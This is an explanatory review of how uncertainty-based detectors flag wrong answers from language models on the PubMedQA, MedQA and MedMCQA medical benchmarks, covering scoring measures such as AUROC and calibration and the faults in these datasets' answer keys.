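# Detecting Hallucinated Answers in Medical Question Answering: Uncertainty Methods on PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA

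## Wrong medical answers and how detectors of them are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have therefore built detectors that give each answer a score, based on signs of the model's uncertainty or on a check of its reasoning, so that a person can review the doubtful ones. Most tests of detectors use collections of questions with known answers, and three recur in the medical work. PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe about the abstract of a published study. MedQA uses multiple-choice questions from the United States licensing examination, and MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Models now do well on all three. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the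 best scored 94.7% on MedQA, 83.8% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA, which still leaves between one answer in twenty and nearly one in five wrong.

One MedQA question describes a boy who wets the bed, drinks a lot of water and has unexplained weight loss, with glucose and ketones in his urine. The candidate must choose which of five further findings fits. In August 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly identified new type 1 diabetes and went on to describe diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), but it chose a blood glucose above 600 mg/dL. The correct answer was decreased total body potassium, which GPT-4 rejected on the ground that acidosis usually raises the body's potassium. Acidosis and lack of insulin move potassium out of the cells, so the level in the blood can look normal or high while the boy loses potassium in his urine. GPT-4 also gave the threshold for ketoacidosis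 as 250 mg/dL, which is no reason to expect a level above 600. A reader who doesn't know the physiology would have trouble finding either error.

The example comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Roy, Khatua and colleagues, 2024), which collected GPT-4's explained answers to 5,072 MedQA questions, 919 of them wrong. For 300 of the wrong answers, 44 annotators with degrees in medicine or a related field saw the correct option next to GPT-4's explanation and marked where the reasoning failed. They labelled a substantial portion "reasonable response", meaning they found no false fact or flawed step. (Not all of the annotators were physicians, and some of the official answers may be wrong.) GPT-4 is an old model by now, but newer models show the same pattern. Nananukul and Kejriwal print two explanations of one MedMCQA question, from a smaller and a larger Qwen model, which match in length, form and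 confidence but differ on a single anatomical fact. They report that wrong answers from the models they ran typically carry one wrong premise through to a confident conclusion.

### What counts as a hallucinated answer

In experiments on these datasets, a hallucinated answer is a fluent answer that disagrees with the answer key, the dataset's official answer. A program extracts the option the model chose and compares it with the key, but doesn't score the explanation. A model that chose the option in the key and supported it with a clinical trial that never took place would therefore count as right. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as hallucinated.

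Clinical writers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any misleading medical content that a model generates. Its examples include a recommendation for a nonexistent drug called "Penmerol", an invented Phase III trial, and amoxicillin for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. Its taxonomy also has a separate category for reasoning that looks sound but is faulty, whether or not its conclusion is correct. Comparing a model's answer letter with the correct one would catch very little of this.

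Other research defines hallucination by whether evidence supports the response. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) separates responses that lack support in a document supplied with the question from responses that lack support in what the model should have learned in training. Under the first criterion, a true statement can be a hallucination if the document doesn't support it. *MedHallu* (2025) contains 10,000 medical question-answer pairs, with hallucinated answers deliberately produced by a generation pipeline. Detectors tested on it judge these planted errors, so the results are little evidence of whether a model's uncertainty can help detect the errors it makes unprompted. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the word "hallucination" because it is ambiguous, and uses "error detection"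 instead. That would arguably be a better name for the medical experiments too, although "hallucination" is now the established term.

### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term confabulation only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes names the mutant protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which isn't. They distinguish confabulations from wrong answers that a model gives consistently, perhaps because its training text contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

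Detectors that ask a model the same question repeatedly can catch confabulations, but not reproducible errors. When a model confabulates, its replies vary across eight attempts, and the detector can use that variation. A reproducible error produces eight identical replies, but so does a fact the model has learned well, so the replies alone can't distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help where a model's outputs are systematically bad.

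Tan and colleagues measured this effect on trivia and science questions. For each question that a model had got wrong, they drew fifteen more answers and called the error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. They then tested semantic entropy, which measures the spread of repeated answers after grouping those with the same meaning. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The models were from 2024 and the questions weren't medical, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the problem also exists in medicine. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found 746 MedQA questions on which all eight answers from a small open model agreed, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them.

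A model may repeat a wrong answer even when it can produce the right one. One test in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) asks the model a trivia question again without the accompanying passage. If the model now strongly favours the correct answer, the repeated error counts as distraction by the passage. This distinction matters more for fixing errors than for detecting them, because the replies to the original question look equally unanimous whether the model was distracted or lacks the fact.

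### Where the uncertainty signals come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole answer:

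P(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as answers get longer. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often average the logarithms of the factors instead, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as having some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Unlike a single option letter, a free-text answer can be phrased in many ways. A model may put most of its probability on one meaning but split it among a dozen phrasings, which makes each phrasing look doubtful.

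The pick is usually random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Suppose a model choosing the letter of its answer gives A 60%, B 30%, C 8% and D 2%. At temperature 1, the program draws with those probabilities, so 40% of the time the answer is something other than A. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises A to 79% and lowers B to 20%. At temperature 0, it always takes A. When the model writes out its reasoning before the letter, a different word early on can change the rest of the explanation. Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, note that slight changes in settings or prompt phrasing can also change a model's predictions.

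Whether a wrong answer looks like a confabulation or a reproducible error therefore depends partly on how many times the model is asked. If a model gives the same wrong option 90% of the time, eight draws will all agree on it in 43% of cases (0.9⁸), and fifteen draws will in 21%. Some errors that look reproducible would therefore change on the next attempt. At temperature 0, practically every error looks reproducible.

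Four families of signal feed the detectors:

- Token-probability methods treat an answer as doubtful when the model gave its tokens low probability.
- Disagreement methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ.
- Stated confidence is the figure or phrase a model reports when somebody asks how sure it is.
- Self-verification has the model check the claims in its own explanation.

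Token probabilities require access that some commercial providers don't give, whereas the other families can work from text alone. A ranking of these methods on one kind of question, such as trivia, can't be expected to hold on another, so they need to be tested on medical questions. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four non-medical tasks with three older open models and found none that was reliable throughout. When they kept the model and changed the task, the average rank correlation between the old and new orders of the scores was only between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 would mean an identical order.

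### How well a score ranks the answers

An uncertainty score discriminates well if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half.

Say a model answers six questions. Its four right answers receive scores of 0.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers receive 0.4 and 0.9. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives eight pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

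Counting pairs also shows how reproducible errors lower the AUROC of a disagreement score. Suppose the model's right answers are all unanimous and score zero, half its wrong answers vary, and the other half are reproducible. The varying errors score above every right answer, so each of their pairs counts as 1. The reproducible errors also score zero, so each of their pairs is a tie and counts as 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and no other formula for the spread of the final answers can raise it.

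The AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions, and a model with 94.7% accuracy gets about 68 of them wrong. A detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.8, would flag 54 wrong answers and 241 right ones. Fewer than one in five flagged answers would be wrong. The AUROC is also a rough estimate here, because there are only 68 errors.

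A detector can also reach a respectable AUROC just by tracking response length. In one setting that Agnimo and colleagues tested, where a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote responses based on supplied documents, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. Longer responses had more room for an unsupported statement. Any detector of errors in long explanations should therefore be compared with a word count.

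People who run a medical system have a more practical concern. If the system hands its doubtful questions to a clinician (abstention), how many errors remain among the questions it does answer? The proportion it answers is the answered share, which many papers call coverage, and the error rate within that share is the selective risk. Here are the six answers again, with the system answering the least uncertain ones first:

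| Answers every question scored up to | Answered share | Wrong among those answered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1/6 | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2/6 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3/6 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 4/6 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 5/6 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6/6 | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the share of questions answered. A score with no information would give a flat line at 33% on average. Selective risk can fall as more questions are answered, as it does here from 25% to 20%, because adding a question the model gets right lowers the error rate. Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason not to pick a cut-off by a simple quantile rule, and methods that guarantee a maximum error rate have to allow for it.

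Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy, rather than error rate, on the questions that remain after rejecting the most uncertain ones, and report the area under that curve. This area averages over every possible cut-off, including ones no hospital would choose. It also depends heavily on how accurate the model was before any questions were rejected. A strong model with a useless uncertainty score can easily have lower selective risk than a weak model with an excellent one, so comparing detectors by selective risk only makes sense when they score the same set of answers.

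### Whether the stated numbers are accurate

Ranking is enough for deciding which answers to check first. A doctor who reads "95% confident" next to a diagnosis needs something else, namely that about 95% of the answers with that label are right. That is calibration. The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

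ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its correctness, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives five answers, three right ones at 99% confidence and two wrong ones at 95%. Every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.4% and the accuracy is only 60%, so anyone who took the confidence figures at face value would trust the wrong answers too. With all five answers in one bin, the ECE is 0.374, and the Brier score is 0.361. Putting the 95% and 99% answers in separate bins raises the ECE to 0.386, so ECEs from papers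 that bin differently aren't strictly comparable.

Now suppose the same model reports 60% for every answer. The ECE falls to zero because 60% of the answers are right, and the AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The Brier score improves to 0.24, even though the new figures can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than this failure to distinguish answers. With enough answers of known correctness, one can work out that "95%" from this model means "probably wrong" and relabel it without changing the order of the answers, but relabelling can't separate answers that all have the same number.

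Entropy-based scores aren't probabilities. Over four options, entropy measured with natural logarithms ranges from 0 to about 1.39, and a value of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of error. AUROC can be computed from the raw scores, but ECE requires first converting them to probabilities, using a mapping fitted on answers whose correctness is known.

### Errors of unequal weight

All of these measures give every wrong answer the same weight, although some errors could harm patients much more than others. A doctor who treats ketoacidosis in the belief that the body has excess potassium can lower the level in the blood enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, because insulin drives potassium into the cells. In another MedQA question that GPT-4 got wrong, a pregnant woman has a tender, cord-like vein near the surface of her leg, and the model answered deep vein thrombosis instead of superficial thrombophlebitis.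 That mistake might lead to stronger blood-thinning treatment than she needs. MedMCQA also includes questions on the relative sizes of the cusps of a child's molar, where a wrong answer would probably do little harm.

Suppose one of the two wrong answers among the six is the potassium error and the other is an error about molars. If the potassium error has the score of 0.9, the system flags it first. If it has 0.4, it ranks below one of the right answers, and a system that refers only its two most uncertain questions for review will miss it. The AUROC is 0.875 and the risk-coverage curve is the same in both cases. False alarms also differ in how much harm they do, since an unnecessary second look takes a minute in a clinic and may take too long in an emergency.

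Harm has to be graded separately. Kim and colleagues had physicians mark hallucinations in models' responses to published hospital cases and rate each one on a risk scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). Atf and colleagues want to tie uncertainty scores themselves to clinical risk factors. An evaluation could weight each error by its harm grade, but the answer keys of PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA record only which answer is correct, so clinicians would have to supply the weights.

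## Research questions answered yes, no or maybe in PubMedQA

Some medical papers have a question as their title and answer it in the last lines of the abstract. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built the PubMedQA test from such papers. They found about 760,000 articles with question titles in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical articles, and about 120,000 of these had abstracts divided into headed parts such as Results and Conclusions. The model receives the title as the question, along with the abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe.

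One PubMedQA question asks whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract describes 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of those who took statins and 33% of those who didn't (p = 0.005). The abstract's conclusion, which the model doesn't see, is that statins seem to reduce the condition, and the labelled answer is yes. Nearly all the questions require reasoning from numbers in this way. In a sample of 200, Jin and colleagues found that 21% of the abstracts gave only the numbers, without words such as "significantly lower" to interpret them.

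The "yes" is one paper's conclusion from one hospital's patients, who don't seem to have received statins at random. People already taking statins may differ from other patients in ways that affect the heart. If a large randomised trial later found no benefit, the answer key would still be "yes", and a model that answered "no" on the basis of that trial would be counted as hallucinating.

### How two annotators settled the key

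Two medical students labelled the questions. One read the whole abstract, and the other read it without the conclusion, which is also withheld from models. If they chose the same label, it became the reference answer. If not, they discussed the question and dropped it if they couldn't agree. They also excluded about half of the titles they looked at because they couldn't be answered with yes, no or maybe. This left 1,000 labelled questions, of which 55.2% are yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. Half of the 1,000 are used for testing.

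The student who hadn't seen the conclusions matched the final key on 78.0% of the test questions, and the one who had seen them matched it on 90.4%. Papers on PubMedQA usually quote the first figure as "human performance". It comes from a single medical student and probably overstates that student's accuracy, because the student helped to settle the key.

The two figures also indicate how often the students disagreed. Neither student could be counted wrong where their labels matched, so the labels must have differed on at least 22% of the test questions, and on almost 32% if every discussion ended with one of the two original labels. Jin and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the rate of wrong labels could be as low as 1%, roughly half the product of the two error rates (0.5 × 0.096 × 0.22). This estimate assumes that the students made their mistakes independently, though a confusing abstract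 could easily mislead both, and it leaves out discussions that ended on the wrong label.

The dataset also contains 61,200 unlabelled questions and 211,300 artificial ones, which a program made by rewording titles that were statements. The program assigned the answer "no" if the title's verb was negated and "yes" otherwise, so 92.8% of the answers are yes and none are maybe. Tests of models normally use the 500 labelled questions, but MedHallu, described below, includes artificial ones.

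### What "maybe" means

Jin and colleagues point out that almost any research question could be answered "maybe", since a treatment rarely helps everybody. To keep the task from becoming trivial, they had the annotators answer "yes" if the study found a significant difference and "no" if it didn't. Annotators answered "maybe" if the paper described conditions under which the answer was yes and others under which it was no, or if the title asked about several things and the answer differed between them.

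In PubMedQA, "maybe" usually means that the findings are mixed, and less often that there are too few of them. A trial with thirty patients and no significant difference gets a "no", even though it may have been far too small to detect a real benefit. Many doctors would call that trial inconclusive, but a model that answered "maybe" for that reason would be marked wrong.

"Maybe" is a claim about the evidence, and a model can give it with as much confidence as "yes" or "no". This is different from the model being uncertain about what the abstract shows. A better model or a second reader may resolve that uncertainty, but if the study itself gave mixed results, somebody has to find more studies.

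Entropy, the usual measure of spread, doesn't distinguish them. It is −Σ p ln p, which for three options is at most about 1.10. Here are three invented cases in which the key says "maybe":

| Case | Yes | No | Maybe | Model's answer | Marked | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "maybe" | 5% | 5% | 90% | maybe | right | 0.39 |
| Split between yes and no | 50% | 45% | 5% | yes | wrong | 0.86 |
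| Confident "yes" | 90% | 5% | 5% | yes | wrong | 0.39 |

The confident "maybe" correctly gets a low entropy, because the model is sure of its answer even though the evidence is uncertain. There is no reason to send this answer for review.

The split model has high entropy and is marked wrong, so this case would count as a success for the detector. The model may have misunderstood the abstract, or it may have recognised both the favourable and the unfavourable findings but not used the label the annotators chose for that situation. Entropy is 0.86 either way, so a clinician reviewing the answer would have to read the abstract to find out which happened.

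The confident "yes" is the dangerous case because it presents a mixed result as a clear one. It has the same entropy as the correct "maybe", so a detector that uses entropy can't rank one above the other. Over these three answers the AUROC is 0.75, because the split answer has higher entropy than the correct one and the confident error ties with it. Using the probability of "maybe" as the warning sign would be worse, because the only correct answer would get the highest score and the AUROC would fall to 0.

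In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) try to distinguish the two kinds of doubt. Their system breaks a question into conditions and has a separate model check each one against the sentences of the evidence. It answers "no" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "yes" if it supports at least one and contradicts none, and "maybe" otherwise. The system abstains in a later step, withholding any of the three answers when confidence is below a cut-off.

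The separation is a good idea, but the rules don't fit PubMedQA's labels very well. If a drug helps with one disease and not another, the annotators' rule gives "maybe", while this system finds a contradicted condition and returns "no". The confidence measure also rules out a confident "maybe", the first case in the table. Confidence is the largest gap between the support score and the contradiction score of any critical condition, and the system returns "maybe" only when all those scores are below their thresholds, so the gap has to be small. A strict enough cut-off would therefore withhold every "maybe" and still let some "yes" and "no" answers through.

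Some experiments also withhold the abstract. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a version called PubMedQA*, in which the system has to find its own evidence. A "maybe" could then reasonably mean that the search found nothing useful, but the answer key is still based on the one paper that the question came from. Accuracy and detection results from the two versions aren't comparable.

### How rarely models answer "maybe"

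The test set has 276 questions with the answer "yes", 169 with "no" and 55 with "maybe". A model that never outputs "maybe" can get at most 445 of the 500 right (89%). Accuracy alone hardly shows whether a model does this, so some papers also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers with that label that are right) and recall (the share of questions with that label that the model labels correctly). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 55 "maybe" questions together count as much as the 276 "yes" questions.

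In Li (2026), *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 78.4% accuracy, about the same as the medical student, but its macro-F1 was 0.586 against the student's 0.722. If the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" average about 0.83, which is plausible at this accuracy, the F1 score for "maybe" would be about 0.1 for Gemma and 0.5 for the student. A four-billion-parameter model that Li trained on PubMedQA had similar results, with 79.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.570. The leaderboard on the PubMedQA website shows the same pattern as early as January 2023, when a system based on GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.558.

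This affects any test of error detection on the dataset. Gemma got 108 questions wrong. If it correctly answered only a handful of the 55 "maybe" questions, nearly half of its hallucinated answers were a "yes" or "no" to questions with mixed findings. A detector's score on PubMedQA then depends heavily on how many of those answers resemble the split case and how many resemble the confident "yes".

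The models' probabilities may contain more information than their answers. Li checked the small model's calibration for each label and detected no miscalibration for "maybe", although with 55 questions only a large error would show up. A model can repeatedly give "maybe" a reasonable probability of 25% and never choose it, because "yes" or "no" is always higher.

The closest per-label results for the strongest recent models come from a different task. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) uses questions about patients' health records and has two labels for indeterminate cases, one for missing evidence and one for ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's Opus 5 had F1 scores of 0.81 for yes and 0.77 for no, but 0.63 for missing evidence and 0.60 for ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed almost the same pattern, while its smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35 on ambiguous evidence. Models can evidently score much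 higher than 0.1 on labels of this kind, at least when the labels are more clearly defined, but they still score lower on them than on yes and no.

### Why accuracy has stayed near 82%

Overall accuracy on PubMedQA has barely changed since November 2023, when GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method reached 82.0%, according to the leaderboard. Wizwand's *Question Answering on PubMedQA (Accuracy and ECE)*, a tracker of published results, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 82.2% in April 2026, and Nananukul and Kejriwal's best result in September was 81.6%. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points either way, so they are effectively the same.

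More reasoning doesn't seem to help on PubMedQA either. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on a large set of medical tests. Higher effort improved results on all but two of the tests, and PubMedQA was one of the two.

A model that never answers "maybe" and still scores 82% has answered 92% of the yes and no questions correctly. Much of the remaining 8% is probably disagreement with the answer key's conventions, such as "no" for an inconclusive trial, and with judgement calls on which the two students first differed. If so, a careful doctor would defend some of the answers that detectors are supposed to flag on PubMedQA.

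Nobody seems to have measured how many PubMedQA questions are faulty. Warner and colleagues had a practising physician review samples from four medical datasets, and they print four examples from PubMedQA. One is "Are reasons why erupted third molars extracted in a public university in Mexico?", which the physician couldn't understand. Another, about a trauma centre, isn't a question, and a third is a bracketed title with "Does" in front of it. The fourth, about how walking and biking rates vary around five schools in Louisiana, makes sense, but the physician judged it to have no clinical relevance.

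These seem to come from the program that reworded statements as questions, since the labelled questions are titles that researchers had already written as questions. If they do come from the artificial part, they are weak evidence about the 500 test questions. The review also gives examples but no error rate, and its comments are about the wording of the questions, not the accuracy of the answers. For a better check, physicians could reread the questions that all 13 models got wrong in AIMS's *MedHELM PubMedQA*, a Stanford database entry that records which questions each model answered correctly.

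### False answers planted in MedHallu

*MedHallu* uses PubMedQA's material for a more direct test. A detector reads a question and a written answer and classifies the answer as hallucinated or not. The true answers are the papers' conclusions. An open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote the false ones. It received the question, the abstract and the true answer, and wrote a similar but wrong answer within 10% of the true answer's length. The length limit stops a detector from succeeding by counting words.

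Three smaller models then compared each false answer with the true one, without seeing the abstract, and picked the one that looked more accurate. A false answer was graded hard if it fooled all three models, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one. Another program rejected false answers that meant the same as the true one. When an answer failed either check, the pipeline revised it or tried again. After repeated failures, it kept the attempt most similar to the true answer and graded it easy.

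Of the 10,000 questions, 1,000 come from PubMedQA's labelled set and 9,000 from its artificial set, so the kind of garbled wording the physician found may be fairly common. About 76% of the false answers misread the question, and only 0.5% contain fabricated evidence. In the example of a misreading, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but irrelevant. An example of incomplete information is "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an explanation of how penicillin treats a sore throat. Detecting such evasive or thin answers is a different task from detecting that a clear "yes" should have been "no".

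The table gives F1 scores for spotting the false answers, with and without the abstract:

| Detector | All, without abstract | All, with abstract | Hard, without abstract | Hard, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Average of general models except GPT-4o | 0.533 | 0.784 | 0.412 | 0.716 |
| Average of medical models | 0.522 | 0.660 | 0.449 | 0.620 |

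Detectors do much better when they are given the abstract. *MedHallu* also reports precision, which implies that GPT-4o mini caught about half of the false answers without the abstract and 86% with it. The results without the abstract are poorer than they look, because a rule that calls every answer false would have an F1 of 0.667 if half of the answers shown were false, and only GPT-4o beat that. Hard answers had to fool three models, including GPT-4o mini, so it was bound to do badly on them. All these detectors date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

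Letting the detectors reply "not sure" raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, a small gain given that the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers.

A MedHallu detector also has a different task from a model scoring its own answers, because it judges finished text from another model. It can easily reject a false answer to a question that it would have answered correctly itself, but on questions that it would get wrong, it is likely to accept the same mistake from another model. The planted answers are also harder to detect because most were included only after at least one model had judged them correct.

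The share of wrong answers differs as well. With the abstract, GPT-4o caught about 87% of the false answers, and 88% of the answers it flagged were false. Again assuming that half of the answers were false, it must have wrongly flagged about 12% of the true ones. If the same detector checked a model that gets 20% of its questions wrong, as is typical for PubMedQA, only 65% of the answers it flagged would be false.

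## Exam questions and faulty answer keys in MedQA and MedMCQA

MedQA and MedMCQA give a model only a question and some options, without the abstract that PubMedQA provides, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered MedQA's questions from real and mock licensing exams that were freely available online. The dataset includes exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, but researchers who write "MedQA" usually mean the American part, which has 12,723 questions. The team split these randomly into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. To stay within fair-use law, they deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. Some experiments use a five-option version, where a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time instead of 25%.

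In a sample of 100 American questions, 98 described a patient. One describes a 57-year-old man with two months of weakness on his right side. His right forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while his right leg is stiff and shows a reflex that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord. The candidate has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, and then choose what is associated with its cause. The answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1. The vignette also mentions well-controlled high blood pressure, which is irrelevant to the answer.

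*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. The questions cover 21 subjects, including dentistry, and each has four options. They average under 13 tokens, compared with 117 in MedQA. A typical question asks which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica (numbness or burning on the outer thigh) and lists four nerves. The candidate has to remember the answer, the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh.

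A model could get the first question wrong by misreading a reflex or by choosing the wrong disease or gene, and its explanation would contain several claims to check. A wrong answer to the second question is a single misremembered fact, so a detector that works on one dataset may well fail on the other.

Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by exam. The 182,822 training questions come from mock tests, the 4,183 development questions from NEET PG, and the 6,150 test questions from AIIMS PG. The answers to the test questions aren't public, so published MedMCQA scores are often based on the development questions or a sample of them.

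### How few errors the best models leave

The best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tested in 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA, while the best model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 scored 94.7%. Three other models in the 2026 tests came within one point of the best score on MedQA and within two points on MedMCQA, too close to rank. They didn't test Anthropic's models or Google's Gemini. MedQA scores have hardly changed in two years, as OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 96% in 2024, according to *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025). MedMCQA has more room for improvement, because the top candidates in the Indian exams average about 90%.

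In May 2026, Warner and colleagues reported much lower figures of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. These figures are averages over 61 models, many of them small enough to run on a laptop, so they don't represent the state of the art.

The best model makes only about 68 errors on MedQA. With so few errors, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07, which is too wide to detect most published differences between detectors. A model with 83.8% accuracy would make about 680 errors on the full MedMCQA development set, and the margin would shrink to about ±0.02. Researchers who want more errors from MedQA have to use weaker models, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

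The multiple-choice format also hides errors that models make when they have no options to choose from. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and had another model compare the free-text answers with the answer key, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA and from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA. Part of that drop is an artefact, because some questions have no single answer without the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a molar. But patients and doctors don't supply four options with their questions, and the errors that models make without options are largely absent from these experiments.

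### Questions with missing parts

The physician who reviewed PubMedQA for Warner and colleagues also reviewed samples from MedQA and MedMCQA. One MedQA question refers to a photograph of a woman's nails that the dataset doesn't contain. Another refers to a missing ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and asks how to treat a man with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and low blood pressure. A third begins "Please refer to the summary above", but there is no summary. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) also removed a MedQA question because its figure was missing.

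The MedMCQA examples are worse. One question is about the concentration of tropicamide, a drug that widens the pupil, and its options are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, without units. The eye drops commonly come at 1%, so 0.01 is correct only if the numbers are fractions rather than percentages. Another question begins "HIV can", and its options include "Cross blood-brain barrier" and "RNA virus". Both are true of HIV, but only the first completes the sentence grammatically. A third is about blade angles in dental scaling, and its four options are just the letters A to D.

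Pal and colleagues tried to remove faulty questions from MedMCQA. They filtered out those with images or missing options and ran the rest through a spelling checker and a grammar tool. But their paper includes a question on the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis (Chagas disease) whose options are miltefosine, amphotericin, amphotericin and amphotericin, and only the last is marked correct. The usual treatments, benznidazole and nifurtimox, aren't listed.

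That question would also distort an uncertainty score. A model that is certain of amphotericin might spread its answers evenly over B, C and D, giving an entropy of 1.10 out of a possible 1.39. If the answers are grouped by meaning instead of by letter, the entropy is zero. Two-thirds of those identical answers would count as hallucinated.

The program that grades the answers can also make mistakes. In early experiments, Warner and colleagues found that it marked correct choices wrong because of their format, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. They wrote a grader that accepts more formats, but it can still miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

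### How often the key is wrong

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a way to count faulty questions in MedQA. Raters answered each question themselves, choosing as many options as they liked or none, and noted whether any missing information was critical. They then saw the official answer and could revise their own. A question counted as a label error if a revised answer still excluded the official one, and as ambiguous if it still included several options. Showing raters the official answer probably makes the count conservative, since some will defer to it. The count also depends on whether a majority of raters or all of them must agree on a fault.

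Faults are much more common among the questions that models "get wrong". *FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions, 255 of which an early 2024 version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. The second clinician to review each question agreed with the key on about 54% of them, and with GPT-4 on about 54% too. These figures overlap because GPT-4 matched the key on a fifth of the questions. Where the two differed, the clinicians agreed with the key about as often as with GPT-4. Clinicians also make mistakes, especially outside their own specialty, so these results don't show that 46% of the keys are wrong.

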